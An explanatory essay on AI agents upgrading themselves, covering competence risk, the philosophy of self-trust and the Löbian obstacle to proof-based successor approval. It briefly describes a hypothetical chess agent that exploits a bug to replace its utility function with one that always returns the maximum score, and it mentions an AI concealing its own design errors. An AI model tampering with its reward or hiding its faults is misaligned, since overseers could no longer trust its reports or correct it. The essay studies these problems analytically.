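# Can an agent trust its own upgrades? Self-modification and the risk to competence

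## What does it mean for an agent to upgrade itself, and what can go wrong?

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own code, weights, memory or reasoning methods that carries over to its later behaviour. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that are set by training and determine what the network does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent roughly as an AI that makes plans to achieve a goal and carries them out over many steps, for example by creating files, acting on websites or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An upgrade is a self-modification intended to make the agent more capable. The successor is the agent that exists after the change, whether it is the original system with parts altered or a new system that replaces it. Competence risk is the chance that an upgrade leaves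 the successor less able, less stable or worse at reasoning, whatever its goals.

The idea is nearly as old as computing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces it to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". This process, in which each improved version helps to make the next, is now called recursive self-improvement. John von Neumann wrote that automata that build other automata degenerate below some critical level of complexity, and that each generation can surpass the last only above that level.

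### Why an agent would try

The standard argument that AI agents will want to upgrade themselves is that reasoning better tends to help an agent achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and again in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster benefits for the whole of its future. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals all have some reason to pursue cognitive enhancement as a means to those goals. He allowed exceptions, since intelligence takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. He thought the reason was strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence.

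The discussion so far assumes that upgrades work, but an agent can only choose to attempt one, and an attempt has several possible results. In decision theory, the value of such a gamble is its expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an action's expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent expects 50 units of utility if it stays as it is, 60 after a good upgrade and 10 after a botched one. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected utility is 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which exceeds 50 only when *p* is above 0.8. With these figures, an agent with a 75 per cent chance of a successful upgrade has higher expected utility if it stays as it is.

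Timing also matters, because most formal models discount the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at every step. They multiply what it earns at step *t* by γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. With γ at 0.99, earning half a unit per step forever adds up to the 50 units in the example. Suppose the upgrade is certain to succeed and raises earnings to 0.6 per step, but the agent earns nothing for the first ten steps. Its total is then about 54 units, so it should upgrade. With γ at 0.9, the total is about 2 units with the upgrade and 5 without it, so the agent should not upgrade.

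Bostrom's exceptions are about the resources that extra ability requires and how useful it is to the agent. They don't cover the possibility that the enhancement itself goes wrong. Omohundro called self-modification "very sensitive" and expected systems to study themselves in detail before trying it, but the accident he described was a change that subtly altered the system's goals.

### Losing ability and changing goals

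Goal drift is a change in what an agent pursues, as distinct from how well it pursues it. Everitt and colleagues describe a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer, which leaves its mission unchanged but makes it worse at carrying it out. They also describe a chess agent whose goal changes. The agent plays through a text interface and discovers that a bug lets it submit a command in place of a move. It uses the command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score, so it is as skilled at chess as before but no longer has any reason to win.

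Much of the theory of self-modification is about cases like the chess agent. Bostrom argues that an agent has good reason to protect its final goals, because a future self that shares them will work to achieve them. But protecting its goals doesn't prevent an accident like the rover's. Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as utilities, so an agent with the right goals can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. For example, suppose an agent manages a hospital's stock of drugs, and its goal is that no patient should go without. After an upgrade, it underestimates how often demand surges. Its goal hasn't changed, but it confidently orders too little until the shelves are empty. It will also use those estimates when it considers its next upgrade.

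An observer may find it hard to tell which of the two has happened. As Everitt and colleagues point out, in the ordinary case where an agent cannot modify itself, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives that behaviour the highest score. The hospital agent orders just as an agent that preferred half-empty shelves would. The difference is in how it would respond to correction, since better information about demand should change what the hospital agent does, provided it can still take the information in.

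### The ways an AI can change itself

Most current agents consist of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network whose weights hold what it has learned. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program around the model. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold includes the fixed instructions that come before every call to the model, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts the final answer from its response. Other papers divide the agent more finely. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates it into model, context (memory and prompts), tools and architecture. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) separates it into model parameters (weights and similar numbers), memory, tools and workflow.

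For the purpose of asking what might break, five routes are worth keeping apart:

- Editing weights means overwriting chosen numbers in the network directly, usually to alter one fact or habit.
- Retraining leaves the choice of numbers to a learning procedure, which adjusts them, often in great quantity, until the model scores better on new examples or earns more reward.
- Rewriting the scaffold changes program text, which a person or another program can read line by line.
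- Changing memory or prompts is the lightest of the five. The agent stores a lesson or a new standing instruction, and later runs read it.
- Building a successor means designing and training a new model, which may share no code or weights with its maker.

The word "self" is hard to apply to the last of these. Yampolskiy asks what the word refers to once most of the source code is gone, and suggests regarding such a system as trying to create a different one that is better at achieving the same goals.

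Research systems already take several of these routes within limits that people set. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own scaffold while its model stays fixed. STaR instead changes the model, by training it on reasoning it has produced. Hebbar and colleagues compare fifteen systems or families of systems, and only their own system, SIA, fully edits both scaffold and model. People give SIA a task and an automatic grader, called a verifier. One language model writes the first scaffold. After each run, a "Feedback-Agent" reads the complete log and the scores, then decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or retrain the weights. If it retrains them, it also chooses the training method. On a test of Chinese criminal cases with 191 possible charges, scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 per cent, and retraining raised it to 70.1.

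SIA's loop runs without further human help. Its Feedback-Agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes the decisions and retrains a separate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. SIA is therefore a self-modifying agent only if the whole system counts as the agent, and even then the upgrades don't change the Feedback-Agent.

Laboratories decide on upgrades to the large commercial models, but the models do more and more of the work leading up to those decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new Claude by asking it to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People still chose which problems to work on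 and which results to trust. Yampolskiy calls this combination of human and AI work indirect recursive self-improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes all the modifications itself. That was still a forecast in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying that AI systems could become capable of it "in the near future".

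The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed upgrade, and the division of control over it between laboratory and model is already slightly unclear. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge.

### How an upgrade can fail

Some upgrades break something at once. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and by testing one setting at a time it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. No agent was upgrading itself in that case, but the bug was of the more fortunate sort, because the damage was too widespread to overlook. Less obvious bugs can go unnoticed. When Anthropic looked back over past incidents on claude.ai,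 it found that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is a useful improvement, since engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds.

An upgrade can also work well for a while before it causes instability. An agent that writes lessons into its memory might record a mistaken one, act on it, and then store further lessons based on it. A network might behave normally after one edit but degrade after many. A short trial would miss these failures. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, observes in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that bugs arise in situations nobody anticipated or tested. He is still fairly relaxed about the problem, because he estimates that the Number of changes that matter is in the tens, few enough to scrutinise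 each one carefully. Ten successive improvements of 30 per cent, for example, multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold. His estimate holds if changes arrive in a few large packages, as new models do, but it is less reassuring for an agent that revises its memory after every task.

An upgrade can also weaken or remove an ability that no one tested. Yampolskiy notes that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a decline in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report and checks whether the model's repair passes the project's own tests. A benchmark result is a proxy score, a stand-in for the true score, which is the performance that matters. SIA's 70.1 per cent measures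 how well it assigns criminal charges. If retraining had made the model worse at arithmetic or French, that score would be the same. Researchers use the term collateral damage for losses in abilities the change was not meant to affect.

The worst place for an upgrade to cause damage is the faculty that would detect it. Suppose an agent revises how it weighs evidence and mistakenly makes itself discount unfavourable results. When its next self-test goes badly, it explains the result away and concludes that the upgrade succeeded. The error stays hidden even though the agent has no motive to hide it. Christiano also thinks the biggest concern is design errors that conceal themselves, but he has in mind an AI that has acquired a motive to hide them, and he expects that very specific kind of bug to be fairly easy to avoid.

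Christiano also argues that an agent will strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency when it designs a successor if it shares our values and has well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things it thinks 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. This is persuasive for a first upgrade, but the argument applies to a second only if the first left the agent well calibrated. An agent checking this alone would have to rely on judgement that the first upgrade may have impaired.

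## Can an agent judge an upgrade with the faculties the upgrade will change?

Before an upgrade, an agent can judge the proposed change only with the faculties it already has. If the upgrade changes how it reasons, the new reasoning may be too advanced for those faculties to assess, just as a beginner at chess can't tell whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder. After the upgrade, the successor may understand the new reasoning, but it has to use that reasoning to judge whether it is sound, and a fault that distorts its other judgements may distort this one too. Philosophers have studied both problems in humans, who also have to evaluate their own reasoning by using it.

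### Judging new reasoning by the old

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, considered someone looking for an inductive method to trust, meaning a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. This person wants the most accurate method, but needs some method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compared the problem to choosing among consumer magazines that publish rankings of consumer magazines. To find the best magazine from these rankings, a reader must first choose which magazine to consult.

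Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. Trust in a method without this property is unstable, because anyone who accepts its estimates should switch to a better method, and perhaps switch again, until they reach an immodest one. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust, but that it is "too easy to come by" to be a good reason for trust. He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it and sees the answer "Yes".

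A self-recommending method can be bad even when it looks respectable. Lewis examined a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed for predicting what kind of thing will turn up next. Suppose there are *k* kinds, and an agent has seen *s* things, of which *s*<sub>*i*</sub> were of kind *i*. It estimates the chance that the next thing will be of kind *i* as

(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

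The number λ works like a number of imaginary observations spread evenly over the kinds, so a larger λ makes the method more cautious. If balls are either black or white and λ is 2, drawing one white ball gives a chance of 2/3 that the next is white. If λ is 0, the chance is 1. Lewis measured accuracy by average squared error and proved that, for any sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. When everything in the sample is of the same kind, that method is λ = 0, which gives certainty after a single ball. He took this as a reason to question his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, rather than to adopt the method.

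An agent that upgrades its reasoning whenever its current reasoning favours a rival will stop when it reaches a method that endorses itself, whether that method is excellent or amounts to consulting a crystal ball. New evidence may lead it to switch again, because a method that endorses itself on one body of evidence may not do so on another. An agent whose method already endorses itself may also turn down a better one, because it will estimate that none of the alternatives it considers is more accurate. It can still see the value of upgrades that give it more speed or memory without changing its method.

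### Judging new reasoning by itself

Suppose the agent upgrades, and its successor tries to check its own reliability from its record of past successes. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, analysed this kind of argument for sense perception. To show that eyesight is reliable, someone could collect a large sample of beliefs formed by sight and count how many were true. One might be that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check this belief is to look out of the window, which relies on eyesight. A camera doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph.

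Alston called a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. Arguments for their reliability are "epistemically circular", meaning that nobody would accept the premises without already trusting the source in practice. Unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

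Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a belief based on sight is justified as long as the believer has no strong reason to doubt it. A person can then justifiably believe there is a goldfinch without first proving that eyesight is reliable, and can use many such beliefs as evidence that eyesight is reliable. The argument has no force for someone who really doubts eyesight, but it can give someone who already relies on eyesight reasons to think it reliable.

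This defence assumes that the source confers justification, which is in doubt after an upgrade. A favourable record gives the successor good reason to trust its faculties if they are sound. But a successor with faulty faculties may mark its own mistakes as correct and compile an equally favourable record, which it might be unable to distinguish from one that sound faculties produced.

### Deciding in advance how far to trust the successor

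An agent might do better to settle the matter before the upgrade, while its old faculties still work. van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a rule about how present opinions should relate to future ones, called the reflection principle. For precise probabilities it can be written as

P(*A* | *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

Here P is the agent's present probability and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is its probability at a later time *t*. The agent should now believe *A* to degree *x* on the supposition that it will believe *A* to degree *x* at *t*. A more general version requires only that its present opinion lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to hold. In van Fraassen's example, a weather forecaster's evening announcement of a 50 per cent chance of rain is already faulty, because his own procedures will bring the figure below 20 per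 cent by morning whatever data arrive overnight.

The principle seems to fail when people expect their judgement to deteriorate. Ulysses knows that when he hears the sirens he will think that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness, but this gives him no reason to think so now. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) gives another example, a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen kept the principle and argued that these cases don't violate it. On his view, it doesn't apply to a future state so disordered that the person no longer forms genuine opinions, just as it doesn't apply to death.

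Van Fraassen handled milder cases by appealing to integrity. In one example, a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she shouldn't simply predict that she will become a materialist, because the warning lets her commit to changing her mind only for good reasons and treat any new sympathy for materialism with suspicion. If the deficiency also destroys her ability to do this, he counts her as disabled.

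Both defences suit a person who knows that a change will be harmful, but an agent considering an upgrade doesn't know whether it will be. Under Jeffrey's amendment, the agent would have to decide whether the upgrade was a reasonable change before it could apply the principle. It should defer to a sound successor and ignore a badly damaged one, so its trust has to depend on the probability that the successor will be sound, which the reflection principle doesn't supply. The scientist's resolution to be careful is also least useful when an upgrade changes the ability to be careful.

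### Whether a faulty successor would notice

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to produce false beliefs, and argue that the two call for very different responses. In an example of theirs that Christensen discusses, a geologist studies the record of a certain Professor Z and concludes that most of Z's views on geology are wrong. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Evidence that her views are mostly mistaken is evidence against each of them, so she should change them until she no longer expects most of them to be mistaken. Egan and Elga prove that there are limits to how mistaken a person can reasonably believe they are about a subject.

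So a successor with coherent beliefs will seldom report that its current views on a subject are mostly wrong, since it would revise them as soon as it thought so. We should expect both sound and faulty successors to think well of themselves. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) disagrees with Egan and Elga about real people, and describes cases in which thinking of oneself as an anti-expert makes one more rational. Even if he is right, an agent would need some reason to think this of itself, such as the one the geologist found by reading her own record as if it were a stranger's.

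A successor could also have evidence that upgrades of its type often damage reasoning, even though its own reasoning seems fine. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a volunteer who drinks coffee and then solves a simple puzzle. Told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, the volunteer concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time. Those people feel normal and are extremely confident of absurd answers.

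Christensen argues that the volunteer should become much less confident, even if they are among the 20 per cent who are immune and their answer is correct. The volunteer can't rule out the drug's influence on the grounds that the answer is obviously right, because people affected by the drug would find that argument just as convincing. They have to "bracket" their reasons for the answer, at least to some extent, and assess their reliability on other grounds. A successor that finds its new reasoning obviously correct is in the same position.

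The drug gives no reason for doubt to a friend who is solving the same puzzle but didn't drink the coffee. An unmodified copy of the agent could therefore give full weight to reasoning that the successor has to set aside. Judgements from before the change may also keep their value. Christensen considers a scientist who decides on Sunday what an experimental result would show, and learns on Monday that someone has drugged her breakfast. If she could remember Sunday's judgement perfectly and trust the memory completely, she might rely on it. But she would lose that reassurance if the drug also distorted memory. An agent therefore has reason to store its earlier judgements where the upgrade can't alter them.

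With this caution, a successor whose upgrade worked has to discount its own reasoning even though it reasons better than its predecessor. Christensen accepts that even a flawless reasoner should lose confidence if she has strong but misleading evidence of being drugged, although her beliefs will then fit the rest of her evidence less well. There is no settled rule for such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who saw a person at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, and it is not obvious which evidence should carry more weight. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends a probabilistic framework in which people adjust their confidence in a claim according to how reliable they are about similar claims.

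### How much an approval should count

Probabilities also show what an approval is worth. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose an agent knows that 70 per cent of upgrades of a certain type are good and the rest are bad. It runs the proposed successor as a trial copy and consults a judge before adopting it. The judge is independent, in the sense that the upgrade doesn't affect it. It approves 90 per cent of good upgrades and 20 per cent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved upgrade is good is

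(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

Out of 1,000 upgrades, the judge would approve 630 good ones and 60 bad ones, so about 91 per cent of its approvals would be correct. If the judge rejected an upgrade, the agent's confidence that the upgrade was good should fall to about 23 per cent.

Now suppose the successor is the judge, and a faulty successor always approves itself. If a good successor always does so too, the successors approve all 1,000 upgrades, of which 700 are good. The agent's confidence stays at 70 per cent, so the approval carries no information. If good successors are more self-critical and approve themselves only 90 per cent of the time, only good successors ever reject themselves, so approval is weak evidence against the upgrade and confidence falls to 68 per cent.

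In an intermediate case, half of the bad upgrades damage the judge so that it always approves, and the other half leave it intact. The judge would then approve 60 per cent of bad upgrades.

| Judge | Approves good upgrades | Approves bad upgrades | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| Damaged by half of bad upgrades | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Damaged by every bad upgrade | 90% | 100% | 68% |
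| Always approves | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The agent in the earlier expected-utility example needed a chance of success above 80 per cent, so only the independent judge's approval would justify going ahead. If a second judge with the same error rates also approved, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, confidence would rise to 98 per cent. Approval from the successor that always approves itself would leave confidence at 70 per cent, even if the agent asked it a thousand times.

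The 70 per cent in this calculation is an assumption. If the agent had estimated it from earlier upgrades that judged themselves, its records might contain only successes, which would make the estimate far too high. The agent also needs the judge's error rates, which it could get from tests on upgrades whose quality is already known. Alston's problem returns if the agent uses a suspect faculty to obtain either figure.

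### Ways out of the circle

The most direct reply is to use a check that doesn't rely on the changed faculty, such as a person, an older copy of the agent or a test with known answers. But somebody has to interpret the result, just as somebody has to look at Alston's photograph. If the successor interprets it, it may misread the result or explain it away. An external check is therefore safer when a bad result blocks the upgrade automatically, or when someone else makes the decision. An unchanged judge stays independent of the upgrade but may not be able to understand it. A judge with good error rates on upgrades it can follow may do no better than chance on one it can't, and its approval would then be worth no more than self-approval.

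Another reply is to change one faculty at a time. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing each plank while the others keep them afloat. Alston similarly wrote that perhaps any particular assumption can be separated from the rest and successfully defended, but not all of them at once. An agent could upgrade its memory, for instance, then test the result with its unchanged arithmetic and judgement of evidence before upgrading anything else.

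This works only if one faculty can change while the others stay the same. That is doubtful for neural networks, where the same weights serve many abilities, and researchers have damaged a model's judgement of evidence by editing its weights. A fault that escapes one test can also affect the next. If an agent upgrades its memory and then tests a change to its arithmetic, it will use the upgraded memory in that test. Mistakes accumulate even if the tests never get worse. An agent that accepts ten upgrades, each with an independent 91 per cent chance of being good, has only about a 40 per cent chance that all ten are. There is also no obvious way to test inductive reasoning without relying on it, since any conclusion from a sample of test results is itself an induction.

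A more philosophical reply is that every reasoner has to take some trust in itself for granted. Alston argued that nobody can fully defend any belief by defending every premise, then every premise used in those defences, because the attempt eventually relies on the source whose reliability was in question. An agent that refuses an upgrade also depends on unproved trust in its old faculties, so the lack of a complete proof can't by itself be a reason to refuse.

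That is a good answer to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't justify trusting the new faculties as much as the old ones. The old ones have a history of predictions that came true and mistakes that came to light, and the new ones don't yet. It also doesn't help an agent choose between two sets of faculties when each recommends itself. As Lewis observed, that choice has to be made on other grounds. Self-trust also needn't be total. In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen argues that even an ideally rational agent shouldn't be absolutely certain that it is ideally rational. An agent that reasons with probabilities can act on its judgement while allowing that it may be faulty. This is harder for an agent that acts only on what it can prove, because Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about the soundness of its own proofs.

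## Can an agent prove that its successor will reason soundly?

A proof seems like the ideal check on an upgrade because anyone who accepts its axioms can verify each step, and its conclusion doesn't depend on the judgement of whoever found it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite would be an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

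A Gödel machine runs two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the cost of computing, the rewards for various inputs and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also state what the machine should maximise. Typically this is the total reward *r* that it can expect from the present until the end of its life at time *T*:

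*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)].

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software and tries to prove that they are useful. When it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. A contributor to the online discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that the proof is about the whole program, not just a new proof checker.

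If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite. Suppose it expects 50 units of utility from its current behaviour and has found a rewrite worth 55. If it would probably soon find one worth 60, waiting might be worth 58, so it can't prove that the first rewrite beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore describes the rewrites it does make as globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

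If the axioms are true, this rule controls competence risk very well. An upgrade can still turn out badly, because the proof is about expected utility, but the machine never makes an upgrade that lowers its expected utility. However, it has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove is useful, even if it has unlimited computing power. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which classes the Gödel machine as a gate that requires proofs, also establishes that no universal certifier of improvements is possible. Schmidhuber replied to such limits that humans can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But engineers regularly accept improvements based on tests, with nothing close to a proof.

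For learned systems, nearly all improvements are of this kind. One example is the retraining that made SIA better at assigning criminal charges. To prove beforehand that the retraining would help, a Gödel machine would need axioms about which cases will come up and what makes a charge correct, and it would have to deduce how a network with more than 100 billion weights responds to those cases. No one knows how to write those axioms or the proof. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that an agent's proofs about its environment rest on probabilities it has to assume, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help.

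### Löb's theorem

Even where proofs are feasible, a successor that also acts on proofs poses a further problem, which comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Since a proof is a finite string of symbols, a number can stand for it, and *T* can then express statements about what *T* itself proves. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". To trust *T* about *P* is to accept □*P* → *P*: if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Löb's theorem is that

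if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it can prove *P*. Let *P* be "0 = 1". If *T* is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 either. That formula amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, so a consistent *T* can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence Ψ that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if *T* proves Ψ, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

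1. If *T* proves Ψ, it also proves that it proves Ψ. Putting these together gives a proof of *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □Ψ → □*P*.
2. By assumption *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □Ψ → *P*.
3. But □Ψ → *P* is equivalent to Ψ, so *T* proves Ψ.
4. Because *T* proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ. By step 2, it therefore proves *P*.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length and uses it to show that self-reference can sometimes help. A program called DupocBot plays a game in which it cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself and the length limit is generous enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.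 This works because the programs make the statement true by proving it, whereas an agent doesn't make its successor's plan safe by proving that it is.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent that manages a hospital's stock of drugs places an order only after proving in *T* that the order is safe, meaning that no patient will go without drugs they need. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that any order the successor places will be safe. It can easily prove that the successor will place an order only if *T* proves the order safe. But it also has to prove that if *T* proves the order safe, then the order is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this implication only for orders that it can already prove safe. If *T* could prove it for every order, *T* would prove every order safe, including an order that would leave patients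 without drugs they need.

The agent also can't show that *T* never proves a bad order safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that *T* fails to prove something would also prove that *T* is consistent, and *T* can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore has no general way to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper and called it the Löbian obstacle.

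Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes some odd consequences. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system as the machine. If the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would permit the machine to act, the machine can't act on the report alone. It has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The machine can't fully trust itself either. It may have a short proof that a much longer proof of such a sentence exists, but be unable to act because the longer one would take too long to write out.

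Its designers could let the machine treat "*T* proves *A*" as permission for anything that *A* permits. This handles both of those cases but not some others. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *T* proves *A*" without being able to prove either half. Or suppose the machine may act only if it proves that a reactor will stay cool every day. It might prove that, for each day, *T* proves that the reactor stays cool on that day, and still be unable to prove that the reactor stays cool every day.

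The obstacle doesn't arise if the successor uses a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and form *T*<sub>1</sub> by adding the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same assumption about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that acts on proofs in *T*<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>4</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>3</sub>. The upgrades end at *T*<sub>0</sub>, after five steps. Starting with a system stronger than all the numbered ones doesn't help much, because once a successor uses a numbered system, that number limits how many upgrades remain.

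Each successor can also prove strictly less than its predecessor. An agent that uses this method avoids unsound successors but is certain to lose a little reasoning power with every upgrade.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The agent wouldn't need to trust its successor's proofs if it could predict and check every choice the successor would make. But then it would have little use for the successor, just as someone who could predict a chess champion's every move would already play as well as the champion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the work on this problem, use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about a successor whose exact choices the reasoner can't predict.

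The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. They couldn't verify the general by listing what it will do, because much of its value lies in strategies nobody has thought of, so they would need more abstract reasons to trust it. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives a simpler example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know exactly what those thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning.

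In the usual model, a rational agent calculates the expected utility of each option, which requires working out what its successor would do. In a 2015 paper announced in MIRI's *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued that this model fails to reflect the Vingean principle. Proofs fit the principle better, because one general argument can cover choices that nobody has worked out. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

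### Ways round the obstacle in logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value is left open. It has an axiom weaker than full self-trust: if the system proves a claim about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the claim holds for κ − 1. An agent has to prove that its plan will stay safe for κ steps. Its successor will have to prove the same, and the agent can trust the successor's guarantee for κ − 1 steps. Adding the agent's own step brings the total back to κ. However, the agent can reason only about the next κ steps, and never concludes that its successors will stay safe indefinitely.

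Stronger kinds of self-trust can lead an agent into error. Fallenstein and Soares described one such error, which they called the procrastination paradox, in a 2014 paper. An agent has to press a button at some point, but any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only after proving that it or a later version will press the button, so today's version can safely wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. The agent needs enough self-trust to approve obviously safe rewrites, but not so much that it can put off its work forever.

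Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a form of self-trust into HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Their method connects claims about what is provable in a model of HOL4's own logic with claims that the program can use directly. They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which the logic can't prove.

Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for deriving *A* from "*A* is assertible". Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. Designers could therefore let a machine act on anything it proves assertible, which would resolve the cases of the assistant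 and the reactor. But the trust would come from the designers, since the machine still couldn't derive *A* itself. The system also has to drop the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

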